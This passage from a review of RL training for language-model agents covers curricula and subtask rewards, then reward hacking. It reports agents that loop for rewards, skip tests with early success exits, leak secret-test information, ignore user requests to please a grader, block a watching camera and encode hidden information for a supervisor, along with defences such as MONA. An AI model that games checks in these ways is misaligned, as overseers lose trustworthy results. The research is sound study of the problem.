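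This makes noisy estimates less harmful. If the agent attempts each task eight times, a task with a true success rate of 30 percent will look closer to the target than one with a rate of 50 percent about a fifth of the time, but choosing it does little harm. Mistaking an impossible task for a moderately hard one is much more harmful.

GenEnv improved a 7-billion-parameter model by up to 40.3 points across five benchmarks. A comparison with tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in advance is a better test of the curriculum. GenEnv got better validation results on the BFCL tool-use test, even when the Gemini set was 3.3 times as large.

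Xia, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Agent0*, dispense with reference answers as well. Two copies of a model take the roles of task writer and solver. The solver answers each question ten times, using a Python tool, and the writer's main reward is

$$R = 1 - 2\,|\hat{p} - 0.5|$$

Here p̂ is the share of answers that match the most common one. The writer's reward is 1 if five of ten answers match, 0.4 if eight match, and 0 if all ten match. The writer also gets a bonus for questions that make the solver use the tool and a penalty for repeating itself. The solver then trains on questions with p̂ between 0.3 and 0.8, treating the most common answer as correct.

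With a tool and training, an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on mathematics tests rose from 49.2 to 58.2 percent. The tool alone raised it to 53.2 percent, so training added about five points.

### Agreement mistaken for correctness

Agreement measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose the solver makes the same mistake in six of ten answers and gets the other four right. With an agreement of 0.6, the writer gets a reward of 0.8 and the question enters the training set. Before any adjustment, each wrong answer gets an advantage of +0.82 and each right answer gets −1.22. Training makes the mistake more common, agreement rises, and the question eventually drops out as if the solver had mastered it.

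Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the most common answer is error-prone when agreement is low, and they shrink the advantages on those questions. However, the question writer gets its highest reward at 50 percent agreement, so the method favors questions whose labels are less reliable. It also loosens clipping on these questions so that unlikely but correct reasoning can become more probable. The gains on outside tests show that the labels were right often enough to help in mathematics. Voting would be harder to apply to a task such as changing a flight, which has no short answer to compare.

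### Impossible tasks and mistaken judges

In *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026) generate tasks for agents that operate desktop software. After each round of training, they sort tasks by success rate. A language model then makes the easy ones harder, varies the medium ones, and breaks the hard ones into simpler tasks for practising one skill. Success rates rose by 3 to 29 points on the applications used for training, without large losses on others.

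People checked 144 of the generated tasks and found 94 percent of them meaningful and executable. The other 6 percent make up a larger share of an agent's failures, because it fails every impossible task. If an agent completes 80 percent of the valid tasks, the impossible ones make up 24 percent of those it fails. A curriculum that creates variants of failed tasks may then spend about a quarter of its effort on impossible ones. Breaking a task into parts can make some of this effort useful if some of the parts are possible.

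Judge errors can cause the opposite problem by making an impossible task look ideal. The judge used by Xue and colleagues agreed with people 93 percent of the time. If a judge wrongly passes 7 percent of failed attempts, 44 percent of eight-attempt groups on an impossible task will appear to contain both successes and failures. WebRL's reward model was about 80 percent accurate. If it passed 20 percent of failures, the share would be 83 percent, the same as for a task the agent really completes 20 percent of the time. Training on those groups would teach the agent to produce whatever misled the judge.

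It makes sense to check attempts at generated tasks for signs that a task is broken before training on it, as K2-Horizon's developers did with their coding tasks.

### Newer methods: searching for harder tasks and weaker skills

Two methods from September 2026 change what the trainer searches for. *Frontier Learning* avoids broken tasks by using programs that generate puzzles together with reliable checks. Instead of choosing individual puzzles, it looks for generator settings, which it calls levels. If s of n attempts at a puzzle succeed, the puzzle's score, called regret, is

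$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[s \ge 1] - \frac{s}{n}$$

A puzzle that the agent solves once in eight attempts scores 0.875, one that it solves seven times scores 0.125, and one that it solves every time or never scores 0. A level's regret is the average score of its recent puzzles. On average, regret is highest for puzzles that the agent solves about 26 percent of the time, which are harder than those GenEnv aims for. Measuring regret requires no extra attempts, because it uses the ones GRPO already needs.

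The trainer mostly samples levels with high regret, and gives a bonus to those it hasn't visited recently, which helps to detect forgetting. It sometimes tries a random level, and it often changes one setting of a promising level to create a neighbour. On the dice problems, accuracy after 500 updates was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed levels, chosen uniformly | 31.9% |
| Fixed levels, chosen by regret | 31.2% |
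| Regret, with random new levels | 33.5% |
| Regret, with altered levels | 62.5% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

Choosing levels by regret made no difference when the pool was fixed. Most of the gain came from creating variants of useful levels. Altering levels without considering regret gave 47.1 percent, so regret helps when new levels are being added. The advantage was smaller in shorter runs, for example 50.9 against 44.7 percent on Countdown after 200 updates. Faro and colleagues tested only reasoning puzzles, and the method needs a generator with adjustable settings. For airline requests, the settings might be the number of passengers, the strictness of the fare rules, and how much the customer leaves unsaid.

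A success rate doesn't show why an agent fails. An airline agent may fail two kinds of request equally often, one because it doesn't ask which day suits the customer and the other because it forgets the fee. *ARISE* (Feng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses tasks by the behaviours that need work. A language model reads recent attempts and writes criteria, each paired with a piece of advice. The agent sees the advice while it does badly on that criterion, and the trainer retires the pair once the agent meets the criterion reliably. During training, the language model added 36 criteria and the trainer retired 21.

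A judge checks the criteria on each attempt, and the trainer tracks pass rates for each combination of task type and capability, such as debugging. It samples combinations with the weight

$$w = \tilde{p}\,(1-\tilde{p})^2$$

where p̃ is a random draw from the range of pass rates that the evidence supports. The weight is highest at a pass rate of one third. Combinations with little evidence get more varied draws, and the trainer reserves some of each batch for tasks that it has not fully evaluated. Early training concentrated on carrying out and checking work, and later training shifted towards debugging and efficiency.

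With a 27-billion-parameter model, ARISE raised the pass rate on SkillsBench, a test of specialist workflows, from 23.4 to 45.6 percent, while VADE reached 38.7 percent. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, ARISE raised the rate from 41.6 to 50.6 percent, while VADE reached 43.8 percent. The agent had no access to the advice during these tests. ARISE also matched, after 50 training steps, the score that training on outcomes alone reached after 150, with the same number of attempts per step.

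These comparisons combine the effects of better task selection, advice and rewards for meeting the criteria. To isolate selection, Feng and colleagues replaced ARISE's sampler with VADE's and kept everything else the same. This version performed better than one with no adaptive sampling but worse than the full method, so tracking behaviours improved task selection more than using success rates alone.

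## Whether training from easy to hard helps

A curriculum that runs from easy to hard changes training in two ways. It adds tasks that the agent can already complete some of the time, and it puts those tasks before the harder ones. Comparing a curriculum with training on hard tasks alone can't show whether the order mattered, because the two runs differ in both ways. Shuffling the curriculum's tasks removes only the second change.

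Training from easy to hard can help most when the agent can't do the hard tasks at first. Suppose an airline agent trains on 1,000 groups of attempts, half on quoting a fare and half on changing a flight, and can't complete a flight change until it has learned from 300 groups of fare quotes. If the quotes come first, the agent can learn from all 500 flight-change groups. In random order, it needs about 600 groups to see 300 groups of quotes. The other 300 or so are flight-change groups that give no signal, which leaves only about 200 useful ones.

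If the agent could already change a flight in one attempt in ten, more than half of its groups of eight would contain both a success and a failure from the start, and ordering the tasks would save much less. If the quotes come first, the agent may also get worse at quoting during the 500 groups of only flight changes.

### Getting a first success

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model a list of the links in a star-shaped graph and asked it to write out the path from the centre to a given end point. When the graph had ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never produced a right answer, so training on the final reward taught it nothing. They then tried three methods designed for rare rewards.

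VinePPO assigns credit to each step of the model's reasoning. The model finishes the problem three times from the point before a step and three times from the point after it, and the step's advantage is the difference between the two success rates:

$$\hat{A}_{\text{step}} = \hat{V}(\text{after}) - \hat{V}(\text{before})$$

If none of the six completions succeeds, both estimates are 0 and so is their difference. The method then gives every step a score of 0. The progress rewards of Setlur and colleagues use the same kind of difference, measured with a separate prover model, so they are also 0 when the prover never succeeds.

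The third method rewards the model for getting at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage variety. When nearly all attempts fail, its formula puts very large weights on making failed answers less likely, and the model ended up repeating the same characters. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model kept training stable, but the success rate stayed at zero.

All three methods worked on graphs with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20 percent of the time before training. Faulty code is therefore unlikely to have caused the failures.

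Prakash and Buvanesh also tried two capable provers for the progress rewards, which solved about 65 and 85 percent of the hard graphs. Steps received non-zero scores about 50 and 60 percent of the time, but the model still solved no hard graphs, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. They suspect that the provers were too unlike the model being trained. The provers may also have been too strong for a good step to raise their success rate much. Each counted as successful if any of four tries was right, so a prover with a 65 percent chance on every graph would succeed 98.5 percent of the time without any steps from the model.

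With no change to the algorithm, the model learned to solve the hard graphs too when half of the training graphs were easier ones with five branches of five nodes. The weaker prover had trained only on these easier graphs, so its 65 percent came entirely from transfer.

Two other kinds of easy graph didn't help:

- With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which rarely works when there are ten.
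- With five branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer in the list of links, and it showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs.

In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, the reward for solving all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones. Mixing all three easy kinds with the hard graphs in equal parts worked, so a trainer didn't have to know in advance which kind would transfer. These experiments cover one model and one type of puzzle, and the method needs some tasks that the model can already solve.

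Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, found the same need for reachable tasks in Blocksworld, where a model plans how to rearrange blocks. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved 4 percent of puzzles that take one move and none of the longer ones. They trained it in random order on different selections of puzzles, with these success rates afterwards:

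| Plan lengths in training | 1 move | 2 moves | 4 moves | 6 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 and 6 | 2.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 0% | 55.5% | 15.5% | 0% |
| 1, 2, 4 and 6 | 98.0% | 100% | 83.3% | 21.1% |

The one-move puzzles were essential for learning six-move plans, even though the trainer never presented them first. In Countdown, the arithmetic game, training on easier puzzles made little difference to this model. It solved 18.1 percent of the five-number puzzles whether it trained on those alone or on all four difficulty levels. It must have solved some of the hard puzzles in its sampled attempts from the start.

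### Four schedules for the same tasks

The main purpose of this work was to test schedules, under the name E2H Reasoner (for "easy to hard"). Parashar and colleagues sorted tasks into four levels and compared random order, strict stages and two gradual schedules. If the levels are numbered k = 0 to K − 1, the cosine schedule samples level k at step t of T with a weight of

$$w_k = \alpha_t\,(K-1-k) + (1-\alpha_t)\,k, \qquad \alpha_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\pi t/T)\big)$$

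With four levels, training starts with 50 percent trivial, 33 percent easy, 17 percent medium and no hard tasks. The shares are equal halfway through and reversed at the end. The Gaussian schedule instead moves a bell curve across the levels:

$$w_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x_t-k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right), \qquad x_t = (t/T)^{\beta}\,(K-1)$$

A small σ concentrates training on one level at a time, and a small β moves it quickly past the easy levels. With both at 0.5, trivial tasks make up 88 percent of training at the start but only about 1 percent a quarter of the way through.

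The table gives success rates on the hardest level used in training, in percent. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Model and task | Untrained | Hard tasks only | Random order | Strict stages | Cosine | Gaussian, best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Blocksworld | 0 | 0 | 21.1 | 5.8 | 0 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 31.5 | 15.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 17.6 | 38.2 | 46.3 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 48.7 |
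| Llama 3B, Blocksworld | 1.0 | 0 | 38.9 | 0 | 0 | 44.1 |
| Llama 3B, Countdown | 0 | 9.7 | 47.9 | 11.2 | 0 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 24.1 | 7.5 | 22.0 | 28.0 | 34.3 | 32.3 |

The Gaussian schedule beat random order in five of the six rows, but the last column reports the best of three settings for each task. With the 1.5B model, the setting that reached 32.9 percent on Blocksworld scored 18.9 percent on Countdown, about the same as random order. The setting that reached 41.0 percent on Countdown scored 10.5 percent on Blocksworld, and the third setting scored 2.0 and 17.1 percent. Someone who had to choose one setting in advance could easily have done worse than random order. The random-order baseline is also uncertain, since the paper gives it as both 21.1 and 26.3 percent on Blocksworld.

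The Gaussian schedule changes the number of samples at each difficulty level as well as their order. In a Blocksworld run with both parameters at 0.5, it used 1,628 trivial, 2,997 easy, 4,595 medium and 3,580 hard samples, while random order used 3,200 of each. Some of its gains may come from training less on trivial tasks.

The cosine schedule also used 3,200 samples from each level, so comparing it with random order is much closer to a test of order alone. On the puzzles, the cosine order did worse than random order in all four comparisons and scored zero in three of them. On MATH, it did slightly better for one model and 12 points better for the other, although random order had left the second model below its untrained score.

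Parashar and colleagues conclude that easy tasks help at first but must be faded out, because a model can overfit to them and learn short answers that fail on harder tasks. The Llama model's Blocksworld results after cosine training fit this account, since it solved 100 percent of one-move puzzles and 0 percent of all longer ones. But random order worked far better for that model on Blocksworld, even though it never fades out the trivial tasks. Concentrating heavily on easy tasks early in training therefore seems more harmful than keeping them throughout.

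The effect of the schedule also depends on the algorithm. With DAPO, which discards groups whose attempts all get the same result, the 1.5B model solved 96.4 percent of four-move puzzles after training with the cosine schedule and 89.3 percent after training in random order. With GRPO, the figures were 15.5 and 83.3 percent.

### What the sample-complexity theorem assumes

The paper also derives a condition under which a curriculum needs fewer samples than learning the final task directly. Suppose direct learning takes m times as many samples as learning the same task at the end of a K-stage curriculum. Suppose also that each earlier stage tolerates a larger error than the next and is simpler to learn, by factors whose product is x. The curriculum needs fewer samples in total if

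$$\sum_{j=1}^{K-1} x^{-2j} < m - 1$$

In the paper's example, K = 3, x = 1.4 and m = 1.8. The left side is 0.51 + 0.26 = 0.77 and the right side is 0.8, so the condition holds. If learning the final stage takes 1,000 samples, the bound is about 1,770 samples for the whole curriculum and 1,800 for direct learning, a difference of less than 2 percent.

The theorem assumes that m is greater than 1, meaning that the earlier stages make the final task easier to learn. That is much of what an experiment would need to show. The guarantee also includes an error that grows as the stages differ more from the final task, and more samples don't reduce it. The proof concerns a method that learns the values of actions, whereas the experiments used GRPO. The proof also compares a curriculum with training on the final task alone, so it gives no reason to prefer sorting the tasks to shuffling them.

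### Puzzles where order made little difference

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, tested order more directly, on six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. They generated three kinds of puzzle with a known difficulty:

- In LinearDepth problems, each person's number of objects depends on the previous person's, and difficulty is the number of inference steps.
- In PartWhole problems, the model adds up everyone's objects, and difficulty is the number of amounts.
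- In knights-and-knaves problems, the model works out who is lying, and difficulty is the number of characters.

The models were trained on the easier levels and tested on harder ones. The five training orders were random, one level at a time from easiest to hardest, the reverse of that, a range that started with the easiest level and widened upwards, and a range that started with the hardest training level and widened downwards. For each kind of puzzle, every order had the same number of updates.

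No ordering was consistently better than random order, whether the models learned by GRPO or by imitating worked solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after GRPO training in random order and after GRPO training that raised the difficulty one level at a time.

| Model and test problems | Untrained | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, LinearDepth, 11–18 steps | 3 | 27 | 28 |
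| Llama-3.2-3B, LinearDepth, 11–18 steps | 44 | 87 | 87 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, LinearDepth, 11–18 steps | 20 | 28 | 30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, LinearDepth, 11–18 steps | 69 | 75 | 76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, PartWhole, 16–19 amounts | 0 | 53 | 52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PartWhole, 16–19 amounts | 10 | 87 | 85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, PartWhole, 16–19 amounts | 51 | 59 | 58 |

Training raised these scores by 6 to 77 points, while the training order changed them by at most two. Each LinearDepth row comes from 1,024 test problems, so a score of 28 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The one-point difference for Llama-3.2-1B could therefore easily be chance. Response lengths were also almost the same across orderings.

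Training from easy to hard also changed how much practice each level got somewhat, because the trainer repeated the last stage. In LinearDepth, the hardest training level made up a third of the easy-to-hard run and a fifth of the random one. Even with this extra practice on hard problems, the curriculum gave no clear advantage.

Mordig and colleagues limit their conclusion to synthetic puzzles, medium-sized models and curricula fixed in advance. They measured final performance, so a curriculum might still help a model learn faster. Adaptive curricula might also do better, although the one Parashar and colleagues tested had mixed results. It aimed for tasks with a 50 percent success rate. On the hardest training level, it beat random order for both models in MATH but for neither in Blocksworld or Countdown.

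Random order worked better than training from easy to hard in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026). Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained a very small model, with 107 million parameters, on stories about people exchanging objects. A story could be hard because it had a long chain of events or many distracting ones. With 220,000 training tasks in every run, random order beat a three-stage curriculum, which beat a six-stage one. The ranking was the same for both kinds of difficulty, whether the model had to follow events forwards or infer missing ones.

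Zhu and colleagues think that at each change of stage, the model loses some of what it had learned and needs some training time to adapt. The gap between random order and three stages was larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test problems, but they ran each schedule only once. They also suggest that E2H Reasoner and similar studies found gains because those studies didn't fix the total budget. That can't explain E2H Reasoner's Blocksworld results, where every schedule used 12,800 samples.

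### How to separate the two effects

The graph-search and puzzle results are compatible, because easy tasks can be essential even if it makes no difference when they appear in training. Prakash and Buvanesh compared training with and without easier graphs, and their successful mixtures followed no schedule. Mordig and colleagues compared schedules, all of which included the easier levels.

The starting success rates also differed. Before training, Llama-3.2-1B already solved 39 percent of the hardest LinearDepth problems in its training set, so random order wasted few attempts on them. It solved only 4 percent of PartWhole problems with ten amounts, the hardest in that training set, but reached 94 percent on them with either order. A model that never solves the hard tasks before training would be a tougher test of random order. The 1.5B model started that way on Blocksworld, where random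 order succeeded but one Gaussian setting did better.

A trainer could separate the effects with four runs from the same starting model, which should fail all the hard tasks at first. Each run would use the same total number of attempts:

1. Hard tasks only
2. Easy and hard tasks in random order
3. The tasks from run 2, from easy to hard
4. The tasks from run 2, from hard to easy

The difference between runs 1 and 2 measures how much easy tasks help. The difference between runs 2 and 3 measures how much the order helps, as long as both runs use the same number of attempts at each level. Run 4 is a test of whether any benefit comes from putting easy tasks first or just from practising similar tasks together. Testing all levels throughout training would show any forgetting or faster learning, and repeating the runs would show how much of each difference was due to chance.

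E2H Reasoner does not compare its Gaussian schedule with a shuffled run on the same samples (1,628, 2,997, 4,595 and 3,580), which would test the effect of order. R3, which starts a model partway through a solution, provides some evidence on order, since it worked better with its starting points mixed than in sequence.

### Which simpler tasks transfer

Agents can transfer skills from simpler tasks without any schedule. Wang and Ammanabrolu, whose experiments on reward density used the same text adventures, also trained a 1.5B model with PPO on TextWorld games of different sizes. They then tested it on games with more rooms and objects, or with longer quests. The figures are percentages of games won, and every row except the first and last had the same amount of training on four-step quests:

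| Training games | Test: 8 rooms, 12 objects, 4-step quest | Test: 4 rooms, 6 objects, 8-step quest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| 2 rooms, 3 objects | 27 | 12 |
| 8 rooms, 3 objects | 51 | 21 |
| 2 rooms, 12 objects | 27 | 13 |
| Half with 8 rooms and 3 objects, half with 2 rooms and 12 objects | 34 | 17 |
| The same kind as the test | 51 | 59 |

Training on games with more rooms but no extra objects worked as well as training directly on games with more of both. Training on the smallest worlds gave about half that success rate. Exploring many rooms apparently taught the model something that handling many objects didn't. Difficulty doesn't explain the difference, because the untrained model won 7 percent of the eight-room games and 8 percent of the twelve-object games.

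Transfer to longer quests was much weaker, reaching at most 21 percent, compared with 59 percent for direct training. An agent trained on short requests may therefore still need practice on long ones.

The mixture also did worse than the eight-room games alone, so adding every available kind of task is not always best. With a fixed budget, each added kind leaves less practice for the others. On ALFWorld's household tasks, however, Wang and Ammanabrolu found that agents trained on a mixture of other task types did 19 percent better at picking up and placing objects than agents trained only on that task.

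### Tests on web and tool-using agents

Few tests on agents that use websites or tools change only the order of training tasks. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) tested the mix of difficulties instead. They collected nearly 300,000 tasks on real websites and rated each task's difficulty by the number of facts a successful attempt has to satisfy. They created easier versions of hard tasks by keeping only some of the requirements. For example, a request for details about a pianist and a concert can become a request for the pianist's details alone.

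About 80 percent of the tasks in Bai and colleagues' study were easy, but their main recipe sampled easy, medium and hard tasks in a ratio of 2:5:3. Of the four mixes they compared, sampling uniformly over difficulties worked best, ahead of training only on easy tasks. An 8-billion-parameter agent improved from 26.2 to 42.9 percent on websites it hadn't seen in training.

Some evidence favours gradual schedules. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compares a gradual increase in difficulty with random sampling. The curriculum gave stable learning across several subject areas, while random sampling favoured easier tasks and kept the model from learning harder ones effectively. Each subject area had the same share in both runs, but the numbers of easy and hard tasks may still have differed. *AdaCuRL* (2025) reports higher training rewards and better test results with an adaptive curriculum than with shuffled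 data. Its method also changes the reference model that limits drift during training, so the task order may not account for the whole gain.

*Tool-R0* (2026) describes an agent that learns to call tools by practicing on tasks generated during training. The trainer reduces 10,000 generated tasks to 2,000, sorts them by how often the agent succeeds, and puts mostly easy ones in the early batches. The stated reason is that tasks far beyond the agent's ability make early updates noisy and uninformative. Training on the same 2,000 tasks in shuffled order would test whether sorting prevents this.

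## How agents exploit subtask rewards

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score as written but not what the designer wanted. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace it to compression: a trainer turns a complicated aim into a number, and good and bad behaviour can earn the same number. Every subtask reward adds another such number. Agents exploit these rewards in four main ways:

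| Exploit | Example with the airline agent |
|---|---|
| Repeating a paid action | Looking up the same booking again and again for a bonus |
| Stopping at a paid milestone | Finding a new flight, then handing the customer to a colleague |
| Pleasing the judge | Writing an explanation that a judge model likes, with the wrong fee |
| Performing a step for show | Opening the fare rules, then quoting a price from memory |

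### Repeating a paid action

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a set of small test worlds for language models. In one, Boat Race, the agent is meant to complete laps of a track and earns a reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. A hidden score, not used in training, measures whether the agent does what the designer intended.

After GRPO training, models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters repeatedly stepped onto one arrow tile and back off it. For the 7B and 14B models, the visible reward settled at about +22 and the hidden score ended near 0, compared with about +50 for completing laps. The untrained models had shown no such gap between visible reward and hidden score.

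Çağatan and Zhao blame a lack of exploration, since the models found the loop at once and never tried a full lap. The reward design also contributed. A much larger model that completed laps without any training received a visible reward of about +24 and a hidden score of about +48. The visible reward for laps was therefore hardly higher than for the loop, so an agent that discovered laps would have had little reason to switch. Penalizing the agent for stepping back would cancel the reward from the loop, as it does for the circling bicycle.

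### Stopping at a paid milestone

The cautious plan for the flight change is an example of this exploit. The closest measured case is MiRA, the milestone method for web agents, which performed worse with a high weight on progress than with no progress reward. Early stopping is a likely but unconfirmed explanation.

Çağatan and Zhao observed a related failure in a world where the agent must cross an island to reach a goal. The agent loses one point per step, and walking into the water ends the attempt. The 7B model and the smaller ones learned to head for the water, because drowning early lost them fewer points than wandering about. One of three 14B runs learned to reach the goal.

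### Pleasing the judge

A judge model can overrate some outputs, and training then reinforces them. In the PURE experiments, for instance, the process reward model gave high scores to replies such as "Thank you". A model can learn such replies by trial and error, without any concept of a judge, but some models also reason about how they will be graded.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied checkpoints (copies saved during training) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and took a final action aimed at satisfying it in 39 to 42 percent. In one hand-picked example, the user asked for an odd number, but the model ignored the request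 because visible metadata showed that the grader rewarded even numbers.

### Performing a step for show

A search agent can call its tools and cite sources without basing its answer on them. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking and argues that it is especially likely with search tools. When an agent runs code, mistakes usually show up as errors or wrong values, but an answer doesn't show whether a retrieved passage influenced it.

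The usual reward for such agents combines format and correctness:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

Neither term depends on whether the agent used the evidence. Ma and colleagues looked for two symptoms of hacking. The first is a collapse onto a few tools, which they measured with the entropy of tool use:

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K}$$

Here p_i is the share of calls that go to tool i, and K is the number of tools. The entropy is 1 if the agent uses all tools equally and 0 if it uses only one. It fell during the training of DeepResearcher, an earlier agent trained on format and answers. When Ma and colleagues retrained DeepResearcher with more tools, 94.6 percent of its calls were web searches and 3.2 percent opened a page. If the remaining calls went to a third tool, the entropy would be about 0.22.

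Relying on one tool is weak evidence that the agent ignored its results, because the agent could still have read everything the tool returned. The second symptom, reasoning that doesn't change when the evidence does, is stronger evidence. When Ma and colleagues replaced the text of a search result with the single word "content", DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information, then continued. They describe this as typical but give one example and don't report how often it happens.

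Their remedy gives every retrieved passage an identifier. After each tool result, the agent has to state whether it was helpful and, if so, cite the passages it will use. Three rewards build on these statements:

- The citation reward is +1 if the statement is well formed and consistent and the cited passages exist, and −1 otherwise.
- The evidence reward tests whether the agent's verdict depends on the evidence. If the agent answered "yes", the trainer replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and measures how far the probability of "yes" falls. If the agent answered "no", the trainer inserts a relevant-looking passage and measures how far that probability rises.
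- The answer reward combines correctness with a judge's score for how well the cited evidence supports the answer.

The citation reward alone would be easy to exploit, since an agent that always answers "no" and cites nothing passes every check. The evidence reward counters this by checking whether the verdict depends on the passages. The agent earns 0.7 if swapping the passages lowers its probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.2, and 0 if the probability stays at 0.9. This test covers only the verdict, so an agent could still judge a passage correctly and then ignore it when writing the answer.

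The answer reward changes during training:

$$R_a = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \alpha = \sigma\big(\kappa(\tau - \bar{c})\big)$$

Here c̄ is a running average of the agent's accuracy, τ is a threshold, κ sets how sharply the weight changes, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, for example, support has a weight of 0.88 when the agent is right 30 percent of the time and 0.12 when it is right 70 percent of the time. This method anneals support according to the agent's progress instead of the number of training steps.

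Because the total is the average of the three rewards, the citation and evidence rewards keep their full weight throughout, and the agent can earn most of the reward with a wrong answer. Even with α at 0.12, a wrong answer with valid citations, an evidence reward of 0.7 and full support earns 0.61, while a right answer given without searching earns 0.29. This may still suit a research agent whose users need sources.

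Ma and colleagues first had a 7-billion-parameter model imitate examples from GPT-5 in this format, then trained it with GRPO. The figures are averages over seven question sets, calculated from the published results:

| Agent | Correct, according to a judge model | Word overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher, original two tools | 61.8% | 53.9% |
| DeepResearcher, same tools as Proof-of-Use | 60.2% | 52.6% |
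| Proof-of-Use, imitation only | 41.9% | 35.5% |
| Proof-of-Use, full training | 67.4% | 57.2% |

With the same tools, Proof-of-Use led by 7.2 points on the judge's measure and 4.6 points on word overlap. The word-overlap figure is more reliable because a judge model also supplied the correctness reward during training. On BioASQ's biomedical questions, adding an irrelevant tool lowered DeepResearcher's score from 38.9 to 31.8 percent and Proof-of-Use's from 45.6 to 43.9 percent.

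Training without the support score was unstable and often collapsed. Testing two steps per attempt instead of one made training steadier and improved the final result. These experiments show that the added rewards made a better search agent, but not how much less often it cited evidence it didn't rely on. Measuring that would require running the blanked-result test on many questions before and after training.

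### Whether added rewards reduce hacking or invite it

DeepResearcher's problems arose in training that gave no reward for intermediate steps beyond correct format. This supports the view that rewarding only the final result leaves the steps unconstrained and encourages shortcuts. As Wang, Tian and colleagues note, a checker that evaluates only the answer can't distinguish careful deduction from a lucky guess with invented reasoning. Other agents trained only on outcomes stopped searching and guessed, or cancelled a customer's order without asking.

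One argument against subtask rewards is that each one gives agents something else to exploit. Agents rewarded for good tool choices searched far too much when there was no gate, and agents rewarded for required rotations tried every rotation in turn. In the VersaPRM data, step scores often ranked wrong answers first. Boat Race is an even clearer case, since a reward for completed laps alone would not have rewarded going back and forth. But the models never completed a lap during training, so they would have learned nothing from that reward either.

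Agents can exploit a final reward too. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on coding tasks with automatic tests. The model learned to end the program early with a success code, so the remaining tests never ran, and to make the test software skip tests. Højmark and colleagues recount a more recent case, in which the evaluation group METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions, and that this code revealed information about a task's secret tests.

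Removing subtask rewards therefore doesn't eliminate hacking, and adding them can reduce or increase it. Many of the rewards that backfired were given simply for including a step, such as a search or a rotation. The more successful ones also depended on whether the step mattered, for example whether the evidence changed the agent's verdict or whether the search ended in a right answer.

### Rewarding steps that a person approves

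Another argument for step rewards, besides faster learning, is that a supervisor may be able to judge a single step but not a plan of dozens of steps. If training reinforces only steps that the supervisor understands and approves, the agent has less opportunity to learn a long plan that nobody would accept.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed this idea in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the rewards that follow it, so it can reinforce a harmless-looking step because it sets up a hack later. MONA removes this link:

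$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + a_t$$

Here a_t is the supervisor's approval of step t. The supervisor considers what the step is likely to lead to, but what actually happens later doesn't affect the step's reward. The supervisor can therefore approve a clarifying question that earns nothing at that turn, so MONA can still teach the agent to ask.

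Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings:

- In a programming task, a language model wrote tests and then code, and earned reward when the code passed its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the tests had to earn approval on their own merits, and the model didn't learn this trick.
- In a loan review task, ordinary training taught a model to pass on information about applicants in a hidden form that the supervisor would not have accepted openly. MONA prevented this.
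- In a grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

MONA can also prevent the agent from learning good plans that the supervisor doesn't recognise. For example, if a supervisor expects one approach to succeed 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, but the true rates are 55 and 80 percent, MONA favours the first approach. Ordinary training could discover the second, which succeeds 25 percentage points more often. In the grid world, the MONA agent also earned less measured reward than the agent that blocked the camera, although the extra reward came from cheating.

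MONA doesn't protect against a single step that fools the supervisor. If an airline agent writes a persuasive but wrong explanation of a fee, the supervisor may approve it, and training would then reinforce it.

### When penalizing bad thoughts hides them

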